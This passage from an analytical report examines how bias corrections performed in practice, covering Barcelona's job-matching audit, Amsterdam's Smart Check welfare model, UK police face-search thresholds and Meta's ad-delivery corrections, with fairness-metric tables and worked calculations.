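It is not clear how much of this comes from sharing a vendor. Some applicants suit the jobs better than others, so even employers that decide independently will tend to reject some of the same people. The researchers tried to address this by examining a field experiment with about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections there closely matched what independent decisions would produce. But the applications were about equally appealing by design, which removed most of the differences in quality that could make employers agree. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how often separate employers would reject the same real people.

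The simulation with 495 models gives some evidence that people could escape repeated rejection by applying more widely. Every applicant in the sample was recommended by at least 52 models. In simulations limited to positions connected to each person's actual choices, people needed 25 applications to reduce their chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

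The researchers do not break these results down by race, so it is unclear whether the positions with adverse impact caused Black applicants to be shut out more often. An employer could learn more about whom its software wrongly rejects by following Bana's advice to let a random sample of applicants past the screen and see how they do.

### Barcelona's public employment service

The pymetrics records stop at the recommendation stage, but *Applied and Filtered*, by Galdón-Clavell (2026) of the audit firm Eticas, covers more of the hiring process at Barcelona Activa, a city agency that matches job seekers with employers. It uses about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from September 2017 to September 2022.

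The audit divided the process into seven stages:

1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords.
4. The analyst searches a commercial platform called TalentClue.
5. The platform returns matching profiles.
6. The analyst chooses a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews people and makes a decision.

The process looked fair to women when judged only by who was hired. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Shortlisting rates were less equal for some kinds of vacancy.

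| Vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate / men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Some gaps were already present when candidates were matched to vacancies. The average minimum salary was €1,147 lower for vacancies matched to women than for those matched to men, and women's matches paid less in 15 of 20 sectors. Other gaps arose between matching and shortlisting. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of matched candidates but only 14.6% of those shortlisted, while in health care their share rose by 4.9 percentage points. Most sectors showed no significant change between the two stages, so a correction that favoured women in every sector would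 not have fit these differences.

These results do not show who or what caused the gaps. The data contain no information on skills or work experience, and gender is missing from 24% of the records. TalentClue let analysts filter by sex and age, but the agency kept no record of which filters they used, and the vendor did not disclose how its matching worked. The agency did not systematically collect outcomes after shortlisting, so the apparent equality in hiring is less certain than the size of the dataset suggests.

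The evidence on other groups is more limited. Analysts shortlisted 3.5% of non-binary candidates, compared with 11.9% of men, but the data included only 285 non-binary candidates. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's labour force but were absent from the records. Employers or analysts may have excluded them, or someone may have removed their records while preparing the data.

The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The overall shortlisting rate also fell, from about 18% to 9%, which would have halved the gap even if the ratio between the two rates had stayed the same. The ratio seems to have improved as well. If the two groups were about equal in size, their rates in 2017 were roughly 21% and 15%, a ratio of 0.69. By 2022 the ratio was about 0.87.

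Galdón-Clavell found no record of retraining or deliberate correction that could explain this improvement. The mix of candidates, the vacancies or the analysts' habits may have changed. If Barcelona Activa had introduced a bias correction in 2019, someone comparing 2017 with 2022 could easily have credited it with changes that would have happened anyway.

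## What happened when public agencies used corrected models

Amsterdam's welfare model, Smart Check, is one of the few cases where outsiders can follow a single bias correction from testing into real use. The most detailed analysis is Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran Lighthouse's tests itself and sent back totals for each group.

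### What Smart Check was for

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can send a doubtful application to the investigations department. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to city figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint feature by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*.

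The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to replace the caseworker's initial review. It wanted to conduct fewer investigations and find real problems in a larger share of them. People who receive too much welfare must repay the excess, and Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as preventing such debts rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible. The city projected that the model would keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

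The model used 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, the value of the applicant's assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can act as a proxy for ethnicity. They chose a type of model whose scores staff can trace back to individual inputs. Any application that scored above 0.56 went for further checks. According to Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a public list of government algorithms, one employee then decided whether the application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision.

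An advisory council of welfare recipients and advocates persuaded the city to drop some inputs but still opposed the project. In March 2022, the council asked the city to stop the project, arguing that the method was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

### Four ways to measure one gap

The city chose to equalise the false positive share, which is the percentage of a whole group that is wrongly flagged. Officials reasoned that a needless investigation is a burden and that groups should bear it equally. The share is also practical to calculate, because staff need to check only the flagged applications. To calculate the false positive rate, they would also need to know how many unflagged applications were in order.

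Published accounts of Smart Check sometimes mix up the two. Lighthouse Reports gives both for the original model, along with two other measures.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Non-Dutch / Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% | 1.53 |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% | 1.29 |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% | 1.70 |
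| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% | 0.84 |

The often-quoted finding that the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants refers to the false positive share. Among people whose applications were in order, the model was 70% more likely to flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. But its flags were correct more often for non-Dutch applicants.

The base rates can also be calculated from the table. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the proportion of each group that was not worth investigating, which is 53% for Dutch applicants (13.70 / 25.86) and 40% for non-Dutch applicants (17.68 / 43.88). So 47% of the Dutch group and 60% of the non-Dutch group counted as worth investigating. Caseworkers ordinarily flagged only around 7% of people.

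### The reweighting and the second test

The team trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. In May 2022 they ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff re-examined the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants. Besides the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

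The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before they automate a decision. The caseworkers made the opposite mistakes, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

One possible reason for the contrast is that the model learned only from people whom caseworkers had chosen to investigate. If caseworkers investigated Dutch applicants on weaker grounds, more of those investigations would have found nothing, and Dutch applicants would have looked safer in the training data than they were. The same could be true of women. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs an AI research lab at the University of Amsterdam, warned the reporters that a model could learn to suspect an ethnic group if caseworkers had made more mistakes about that group. That would happen if the mistakes were in the recorded findings, but mistakes about whom to investigate can make the model less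 likely to suspect the group.

The team corrected the model by reweighting its training data by nationality. Suppose the data had 100 people with a Western nationality, 40 of them labelled "worth investigating", and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them labelled that way. To make each labelled group count as 50 people, a developer could give each of the 40 a weight of 50 / 40 = 1.25 and each of the 60 a weight of 50 / 60 = 0.83. Among the people without the label, the 60 Western cases would get 0.83 and the 40 non-Western cases 1.25. Nationality would then no longer predict the label in the weighted training data. The city's actual weights were raised and lowered for the same groups as in this example.

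In the second test, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost the same, and the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants had also closed. The gap between men and women remained because the team had not tried to correct it. In internal testing, the model also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved a closer look. The city stated in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

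Two other gaps had widened: the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in how often a flag was wrong, and the difference between full-time parents and people without children in false positive rates. The city had not examined the second gap. Lighthouse Reports calls such trade-offs between measures mathematically guaranteed, but the theorems about incompatible measures prove less than that.

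### The live pilot

The city then piloted the corrected model on incoming applications, and it scored nearly 1,600 of them. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, although the city's register entry lists April to July.

The nationality gap reversed, and Dutch applicants now had a substantially higher false positive share than non-Dutch applicants. The gap between men and women also reversed, and the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The 22% figure probably also refers to the false positive share, the measure the city had chosen, though the published account does not label it.

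The model also failed at its main task. It increased the number of investigations, and its flags were hardly more likely to be correct than the caseworkers' had been.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the reporters that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and some colleagues wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that the pilot would stop. He later said it would have been very hard to justify continuing with a model that had shown such bias. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

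Screening went back to the caseworkers, who also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, according to the city's own analysis. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that the city was choosing another biased process. A 2024 draft letter from the City of Amsterdam to councillors lists the city's protections against bias in manual decisions, mainly a second official who checks each decision and optional training for staff. Neither would reveal a gap between groups unless someone also counted the results by group.

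### Why the gaps may have reversed

The low cut-off explains the extra investigations well. More than half of the training cases carried the label "worth investigating", so the model learned to expect that many. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 / 0.44 = 1.27. If half of the training cases had the label but only 7% of live applicants deserved it, and nothing else differed, the true odds at that score would be

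1.27 × (0.07 / 0.93) / (0.50 / 0.50) = 0.096,

or a probability of about 9%. (The 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, so it is only a rough stand-in for the true base rate.) A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of investigations. It might also have changed the gaps between groups, but the published totals cover only the cut-off that the city used.

The change in base rates does not explain the reversal well. If the second test had the base rates implied by the table, the non-Dutch false positive rate must have been 0.53 / 0.40 = 1.3 times the Dutch rate for the two groups to have equal false positive shares. If nearly all live applicants in both groups were in order, each group's false positive share would be close to its false positive rate, and the model would have been about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants, as it was before the correction. The pilot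 found the opposite. Base rates alone could explain this only if non-Dutch applicants were still much more likely than Dutch ones to be worth investigating.

The reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality. It removed the link between nationality and the label among people whom caseworkers had investigated, and the weights would have been too strong for ordinary applicants if that link was weaker among them. But the gap between men and women also reversed in the pilot, even though the reweighting did not target it and the second test still showed a bias against men. Something else about the pilot must therefore have contributed to that reversal, and it could have changed the nationality gap too.

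The pilot's applicants may have differed from those in the earlier test. The test covered 11 months of applications, while the pilot covered about three months, more than a year later. The city could check for a difference by comparing the 15 inputs in the two periods, without knowing any outcomes.

Staff may also have judged applications differently in the pilot. A false positive is a flag that an employee later decides was unnecessary, and the city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation. If employees in the pilot were more willing to confirm suspicions about men and non-Dutch applicants, fewer of those flags would count as wrong, and the model would appear biased against women and Dutch applicants. However, staff also judged the flags in the first test, which found the opposite pattern, so their habits would have had to change between the test and the pilot. A second employee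 could check for this by re-judging a sample of applications without seeing the person's name, sex or nationality.

Chance could account for some of the change. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women. If the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, a difference of about 22%, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. If it wrongly flagged 240 men and 293 women, the relative difference would be the same, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only about 0.5% of the time. Lighthouse Reports does not describe a significance test for the reversal.

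The published totals are therefore good evidence that the cut-off was too low, and they suggest that neither changed base rates nor overcorrection is the whole explanation. They can't be used to distinguish the effect of new applicants from that of changed judgements. They are also flawed. When the city reran its analysis for the reporters, it could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and the figures for the reweighted model differed somewhat from those in its earlier bias report.

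### What a single trial can establish

Before the city went further, the pilot showed that the corrected model did not meet the city's own fairness standard on that summer's applications and was little better than caseworkers at finding errors. Another test on old applications might well have missed this.

The published comparison does not establish how much of the correction carried over. It compares the original model on applications from 2021 and 2022 with the corrected model on applications from 2023, so both the model and the applicants changed. If the original model would still have disfavoured non-Dutch applicants in 2023, the correction moved the gap in the right direction but too far. If it would already have disfavoured Dutch applicants, the correction made the disparity worse, as happened when Schrouff and colleagues moved a corrected model to cardiac patients.

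The city could run the original model on the pilot applications, but this would only partly answer the question. Staff routinely checked the applications that the corrected model flagged, so many of those that only the original model would have flagged may have no verdict.

A better pilot would have run both models alongside the caseworkers and had employees check the flagged applications and a random sample of the rest, without knowing where any flag came from. It is unclear whether the city did any of this. According to the joint feature in the Pulitzer Center, a human reviewed the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left nothing to compare it with. The human review may have been only the check on flagged applications that the city describes in its register entry.

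### A police face-search threshold, raised and then lowered

Amsterdam officials stopped using a corrected model after it performed badly. British police chiefs withdrew a correction that they said was reducing bias.

Police in the UK can search for an unknown person's face among about 19 million custody photographs. An officer submits an image, perhaps from a security camera, and an algorithm made by Cognitec scores how similar each stored photograph is to it. The system returns photographs that score above a threshold as possible matches. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

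*Facial Recognition Technologies* (National Physical Laboratory, 2025) describes a test of the algorithm that the government commissioned. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who had a photograph in a test database of about 180,000 images and 3,914 searches for people who did not, so any match in the second group was false. The table shows how often the algorithm found the right person and how often it returned a false match, by the ethnicity of the person in the submitted image.

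| Threshold | Right person found | False match, all | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A false match harms the person whose stored photograph comes up, and that person usually belongs to the same group as the person in the submitted image. Raising the threshold is therefore a simple form of bias mitigation. A threshold of 0.90 eliminated false matches for every group in the test, but it created a smaller gap in correct matches. The algorithm found the right person in 98% of searches for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people.

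Ratios can give a misleading picture of this correction. At a threshold of 0.80, the algorithm returned a false match in 9.9% of searches for Black women and 0.1% of those for white women, which led to the widely reported claim that such errors were almost 100 times as common for Black women. At 0.70, the rates were 71.6% and 14.9%, a ratio of less than five. The ratio is much worse at the higher threshold, even though both groups face far fewer false matches and the gap between them is 10 percentage points instead of 57. The ratio of 100 is also imprecise, because 0.1% represents only about one search.

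The mix of people police search for also affects who is falsely matched. When the laboratory used equal numbers of searches from each group at a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top false matches. That share fell to 9% when the laboratory weighted the searches to resemble police arrests, but Black women accounted for only about 1% of those arrests.

The Home Office received the draft findings in March 2024, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026). Wilding and Boffey reported the police response in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Liberty Investigates and the *Guardian*, December 2025), which drew on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and the council ordered a higher threshold. It reversed the order the following month, after forces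 complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%.

The official publications do not mention this reversal, so the evidence for it comes from council documents that the two reporters quote. The council and the Home Office refused to say what threshold police now use. But the Home Office said that, at the police setting, the algorithm finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps in false matches are large.

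According to the council's documents, the higher threshold significantly reduced the effect of bias by race, age and sex but badly damaged "operational effectiveness". The fall from 56% to 14% is weak evidence of that damage, because some of the lost matches must have been false, and the change was meant to remove those. Police probably also lost real suspects. In the laboratory, which used mostly clear photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 lost only 1.6 percentage points of correct matches. Blurred security footage tends to score lower, so the same change could lose many more correct matches in real searches. Investigators could have checked a sample of the lost matches to see how many were correct.

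With the lower threshold restored, the main safeguard was human review. The Home Office says a trained operator and an investigating officer must both examine any possible match, and that officers must find other evidence before acting on it. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of a *Guardian* article, police inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know about these requirements and that some did too little checking. In a small number of cases, officers had relied too heavily on the results and taken inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

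As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to the documents that Wilding and Boffey saw. Nobody knows how many people police questioned after a false match.

Outside oversight came late. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, was in regular contact with the Home Office and police but learned of the bias only in late November 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced an independent watchdog for police use of the technology.

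The Home Office has also bought a replacement algorithm. It says independent tests found settings at which the new algorithm shows no significant differences between groups. Police would benefit from this only if they used one of those settings and kept it even if forces again complained of too few leads.

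## Outside tests of Meta's corrections to advertisement delivery

Outsiders can check Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, more easily than Amsterdam's welfare office or the British police, because anyone can buy an advertisement on its platforms and look at the company's figures on who saw it. Researchers have used this method to test two corrections that Meta adopted after legal settlements. The corrections matter for hiring because who sees a job advertisement affects who applies.

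### How a neutral advertisement reaches an unequal audience

An advertiser chooses an audience, such as all adults in one state, and sets a budget. Whenever someone in that audience is about to see an ad, Meta holds an auction among the ads that target that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

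total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking the ad. Meta usually sets the bid too, within the advertiser's budget.

Suppose the invented warehouse company bids $10 to advertise a job, and the ad has a quality score of 0.02. Meta predicts that one man has a 1.5% chance of clicking and one woman a 1.0% chance. The ad's total value is 10 × 0.015 + 0.02 = 0.17 for the man and 10 × 0.010 + 0.02 = 0.12 for the woman. If the best rival ad has a total value of 0.15 in both auctions, the man sees the job ad and the woman does not, although the company wanted to reach both.

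*Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) describes predicted relevance of this kind as one of three main causes of unequal delivery. The second is competition from advertisers that pay more to reach one group, like the household-goods seller in Dwork and Ilvento's example. The third is a real difference in how often groups respond to ads, which would make delivery unequal even if every prediction were accurate.

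### Special Ad Audiences

The first correction changed Lookalike Audiences, a Facebook tool that helps advertisers choose an audience. An advertiser supplies a list of people, such as current customers, and the tool finds other users who resemble them. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook in 2018 over discrimination in housing ads. In a 2019 settlement, the company agreed to change the tool for housing, employment and credit ads. The new version, called Special Ad Audiences, ignored users' age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school and ZIP code.

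Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, compared Meta's older Lookalike tool with its newer Special Ad tool. They used New York voter records to make lists of 10,000 people with different proportions of men, built an audience from each list with each tool, and ran the same ad to both audiences. When the list contained only women, women made up 96.1% of the people shown the ad with the Lookalike tool and 91.2% with the Special Ad tool. When the list contained only men, men made up over 99% and over 95%, respectively.

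Changing the list from all women to all men raised men's share of the people who saw the ad by about 95 percentage points with the old tool and 86 with the new one. Removing gender and the other inputs reduced the effect by roughly a tenth. Results for age were similar.

Facebook does not report the race of people who see an ad, so the researchers used an indirect test. They built each audience from 10,000 Black or 10,000 white voters in North Carolina, then estimated what share of two far larger voter lists it contained.

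| People on the original list | Tool | Share of the large Black list included | Share of the large white list included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

In this test the new tool was slightly more skewed than the old one. The ratio between the two shares rose from 3.8 to 5.1 for the Black list and from 2.5 to 3.4 for the white list. When Sapiezynski and colleagues repeated the test with 20 separate samples of each race, they found slightly less skew with the new tool. Most people in these audiences were not on the voter lists, so the results only suggest the racial makeup of the whole audiences. They give no sign that the correction did much to reduce racial skew.

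The researchers also tested how an employer might use the tool to find people similar to its own staff. They generated over 12 million possible Facebook company email addresses, about 11,000 of which matched real accounts, and used them to build a Special Ad audience. A generic job ad sent to that audience went to 88% men, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers. Men aged 25 to 34 received 48% of the showings, compared with 15% for the random-number audience.

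The tool ignored the inputs it had to ignore under the settlement, and Sapiezynski and colleagues do not accuse Facebook of breaking the agreement. But users' other behaviour acted as a proxy for those inputs. Because this was a real system that could be compared with an uncorrected version, the result is good evidence that removing demographic inputs can leave most of a gap in place.

A perfectly balanced audience would not have solved the problem, because the auction that decides who sees each ad comes afterwards. The researchers advertised supermarket jobs and artificial intelligence jobs to the Special Ad audience built from random phone numbers. Women made up 72% of the people shown the supermarket ad, and men made up 66% of those shown the artificial intelligence ad.

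### How the Variance Reduction System works

The second correction acts on the ad auction. In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, alleging that its delivery of housing ads broke the Fair Housing Act. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)* page, the settlement required Meta to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing, build a new system to reduce disparities in delivery, and pay a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the act.

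Meta launched this Variance Reduction System for US housing ads in January 2023. The settlement required it only for housing ads, but ProPublica reported that Meta also planned to apply it to employment and credit ads. Meta's vice president of civil rights announced that extension in October 2023 in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023).

The system compares the people who see an ad with the people who could have seen it:

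1. It identifies the *eligible audience*, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and saw at least one ad of any kind on Meta in the past 30 days.
2. It works out each group's *eligible ratio*, the group's share of all the ads that this audience saw in those 30 days.
3. Once the ad is running, it works out each group's *delivery ratio*, the group's share of the ad's *impressions*. An impression is one showing of an ad to one person.
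4. It calculates the *variance*, which here has a different meaning from the usual statistical one: variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|.
5. It changes the ad's bids to bring the two ratios closer together, then measures again.

Suppose an eligible audience has 1,000 men and 1,000 women. Over 30 days the men saw 400,000 ads and the women, who spend more time on the platform, saw 600,000. The eligible ratios are therefore 0.4 for men and 0.6 for women. A housing ad gets 1,000 impressions, 700 of them among men. Its delivery ratios are 0.7 and 0.3, and the variance is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.30, so Meta would have to move 30% of the impressions from men to women to match the eligible ratios. An even split of 500 each would still leave a variance of 0.10, because the baseline is each group's share of ads seen rather than its share of the audience.

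In *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Meta engineers Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues argue that this baseline is justified because Meta already restricts how housing, employment and credit advertisers can target people. They also point out that the baseline's meaning depends on how one interprets the advertiser's criteria. If meeting the criteria qualifies someone to see the ad, the system aims for equal treatment of qualified people. If the criteria are only a rough guide to who might be interested, it aims for something closer to demographic parity.

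A model that Meta trained on past auctions determines whether to adjust each bid. Its inputs are a numerical summary of the user and whether each group has had too many or too few impressions so far. In the warehouse company's auction for the woman, raising the bid by 40% would give a total value of 14 × 0.010 + 0.02 = 0.16, enough to beat the rival's 0.15.

The model does not receive each user's gender or race. To measure variance, Meta uses self-reported gender and estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes, with random noise added for privacy. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if the system succeeds, the effect is the same as using these traits directly. Proxies for these traits made Special Ad Audiences ineffective, but here they let the model favour whichever group has had too few impressions.

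### What the compliance reviewer checked

The settlement requires only a certain share of housing ads, called the *coverage*, to have a variance within the 5% and 10% limits. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives the results for May to August 2024. Guidehouse is a consulting firm that Meta proposed and pays, with the Justice Department's consent. The table covers housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions.

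| Trait | Variance limit | Share of ads that must meet it | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Gender | 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race | 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race | 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met the slightly lower targets for ads with at least 300 impressions. Guidehouse had already verified compliance for September to December 2023 and January to April 2024.

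Guidehouse applied Meta's formula to totals that Meta had supplied, so its coverage figures, as expected, matched Meta's exactly. It also ran Meta's procedure on invented data and found that the results were sensitive to how confident the system had to be before assigning someone a race. It considered Meta's cut-off of 50% reasonable and concluded that neither the cut-off nor the noise added for privacy cast doubt on compliance. These checks are evidence that Meta did the calculations correctly. But Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse ran no test ads and received no information about costs.

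Like the pymetrics records, the coverage figures include no comparison with an uncorrected system, so they do not show how much Meta's system reduced variance. Timmaraju and colleagues report a significant improvement in Meta's own trials with and without the system, but an outside test is better evidence because it does not depend on what the company chooses to report.

Another weakness is that coverage gives an ad with a thousand impressions the same weight as one with a million. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect from a sample of about 33,000 political ads that ran on Meta in 2024. For race, 19% of ads are allowed to exceed the 10% limit. If those were the largest ads, they would account for 79% of all impressions, compared with about 19% if they were chosen at random. Housing ads may vary less in size than political ones. The researchers do not claim that Meta exempted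 large advertisers, but the coverage figures alone could not rule it out.

### The same advertisement with and without the correction

Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of campaigns. Within each pair the ad, budget and type of audience were the same, but the researchers labelled only one copy as a housing ad, which turns the system on. An advertiser who leaves the label off a real housing ad breaks Meta's rules, so they instead used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. They ran three pairs for each ad to measure race and three to measure gender. Each copy ran for 24 hours with a budget of $20 and got about 1,500 impressions on average.

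The researchers drew the audiences from North Carolina voter records, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Because Meta does not report race, they chose Black voters from some parts of the state and white voters from others, then inferred race from where people saw the ad. The two copies in a pair went to different random samples of voters so that the copies would not bid against each other. Chance differences between the samples or in other advertisers' bids could therefore affect any one pair, but should mostly even out over many pairs.

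Variance for race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the system, but with it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance for gender was already below 5% without the system in 15 of the 18 pairs, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well the system handles large gender gaps.

One step in the analysis looks circular. The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of the corrected ads. Corrected ads will tend to be close to their own average. However, the researchers also estimated how many people on their lists Meta had matched to real accounts, and the two methods gave nearly the same proportions (43% and 42% Black), so the circularity probably did not produce the result.

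This is stronger evidence than the Amsterdam pilot's, because the corrected and uncorrected versions ran under similar conditions. It also shows that the system worked on ads for hair products and golf, although Meta designed it for housing. It is still unclear whether lower variance in housing ads helped anyone.

### Fewer people for the same money

Counting impressions can hide a difference in how many people see an ad. Suppose the eligible ratios for men and women are equal, and an ad for a flat appears once to each of 1,000 men and four times to each of 250 women. Both groups get 1,000 impressions, so the variance is zero, but four times as many men as women see the ad. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring *reach*, the number of different people who see an ad, instead of impressions.

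In their 36 pairs, turning the system on reduced reach by an average of 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by an average of 12.02%. Both results largely reflect the same effect, since reaching 9.82% fewer people on a fixed budget raises the cost per person by about 11%. The researchers report these averages without a margin of error, so the figures are better evidence that the system raises costs than of how much it raises them.

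A system can also reduce variance by *levelling down*, which means lowering access for the better-served group without raising it for the other. If an ad that reached 600 men and 400 women now reaches 400 of each, the gap is gone but no more women see the ad. The settlement's targets allow this because they set no minimum for total impressions.

The results were worse for the hair-product ad. In four of its six pairs, both groups' reach fell when the system was on. In a fifth, one group's reach fell substantially without a matching increase for the other. Six comparisons using one ad cannot show how often this happens with real housing ads, but they show that lower variance does not guarantee that an ad reaches more of the underserved group.

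The extra cost may be avoidable. In another 36 comparisons, Imana and colleagues split the $20 equally among four campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the vast majority of cases, this reached more people in each group than a single campaign with Meta's system. Equal spending does not guarantee equal impressions, though. Housing advertisers also cannot use this method themselves because Meta bars them from targeting by gender, so Meta would have to split the budget for them.

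Corpus and Koenecke tried a version of budget splitting in a real Google campaign for a US state agency that helps people start businesses. The original ads had gone disproportionately to men. Google cannot infer every user's gender, so the researchers set aside part of the budget for users whose gender was unknown. They describe the result as a compromise, with less skew than an untargeted campaign and lower costs than targeting only users known to be men or women. This is consistent with the results on Meta, where budget splitting was compared with Meta's own correction, because splitting can cost less than Meta's system and still cost more than making no correction.

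The settlement's targets also treat gender and race separately. An ad shown only to Black men and white women, in equal numbers, could score perfectly on both traits even though no Black woman saw it. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) criticises the system for missing such combinations and for not covering traits such as disability.

### Employment and credit

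Meta says it uses the same system for employment and credit ads, but it has published no targets for them, and Guidehouse's reports cover only housing. The main outside evidence comes from a smaller experiment by Imana and colleagues. They labelled the hair-product ad as an employment or credit ad and ran it with three audiences under each label.

| Label on the hair-product ad | Share of impressions that went to Black users |
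|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The housing label nearly eliminated the gap between the actual audience and the estimated eligible ratio of 42%. The employment and credit labels left a gap of about 13 to 18 percentage points, compared with 18 to 23 with no label. These two labels may have had a small effect, but with three audiences each, the difference could also be chance.

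The ad was the same under every label, and Meta's targeting restrictions apply to all three categories, so neither the ad's content nor the restrictions can explain the difference. Meta most likely runs the system differently for employment and credit, perhaps with a higher tolerance for variance or on a smaller share of ads.

This result is reason to suspect that the extension failed, but it isn't proof. Even under the housing rules, some ads may exceed the limit, and the hair product ad might be one of them. Researchers would need to repeat the test with several kinds of ad, including real job ads, which are harder to test because an advertiser cannot legitimately run an unlabelled copy for comparison. For now, there is good evidence that the system can reduce racial gaps in ads labelled as housing, but little evidence that it does so for job ads.

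### After the settlement ended

Court oversight of Meta was due to last until 27 June 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Neither Meta nor the department appears to have announced whether the system has continued since then, or with what targets.

Public reporting had become sparse well before that date. In January 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice's page *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement To Address Discrimination* had not changed for a year. In December 2023, Austin had promised to post the reviewer's reports on Meta's page as they came out, but as of July 2026 that page had no updates since then.

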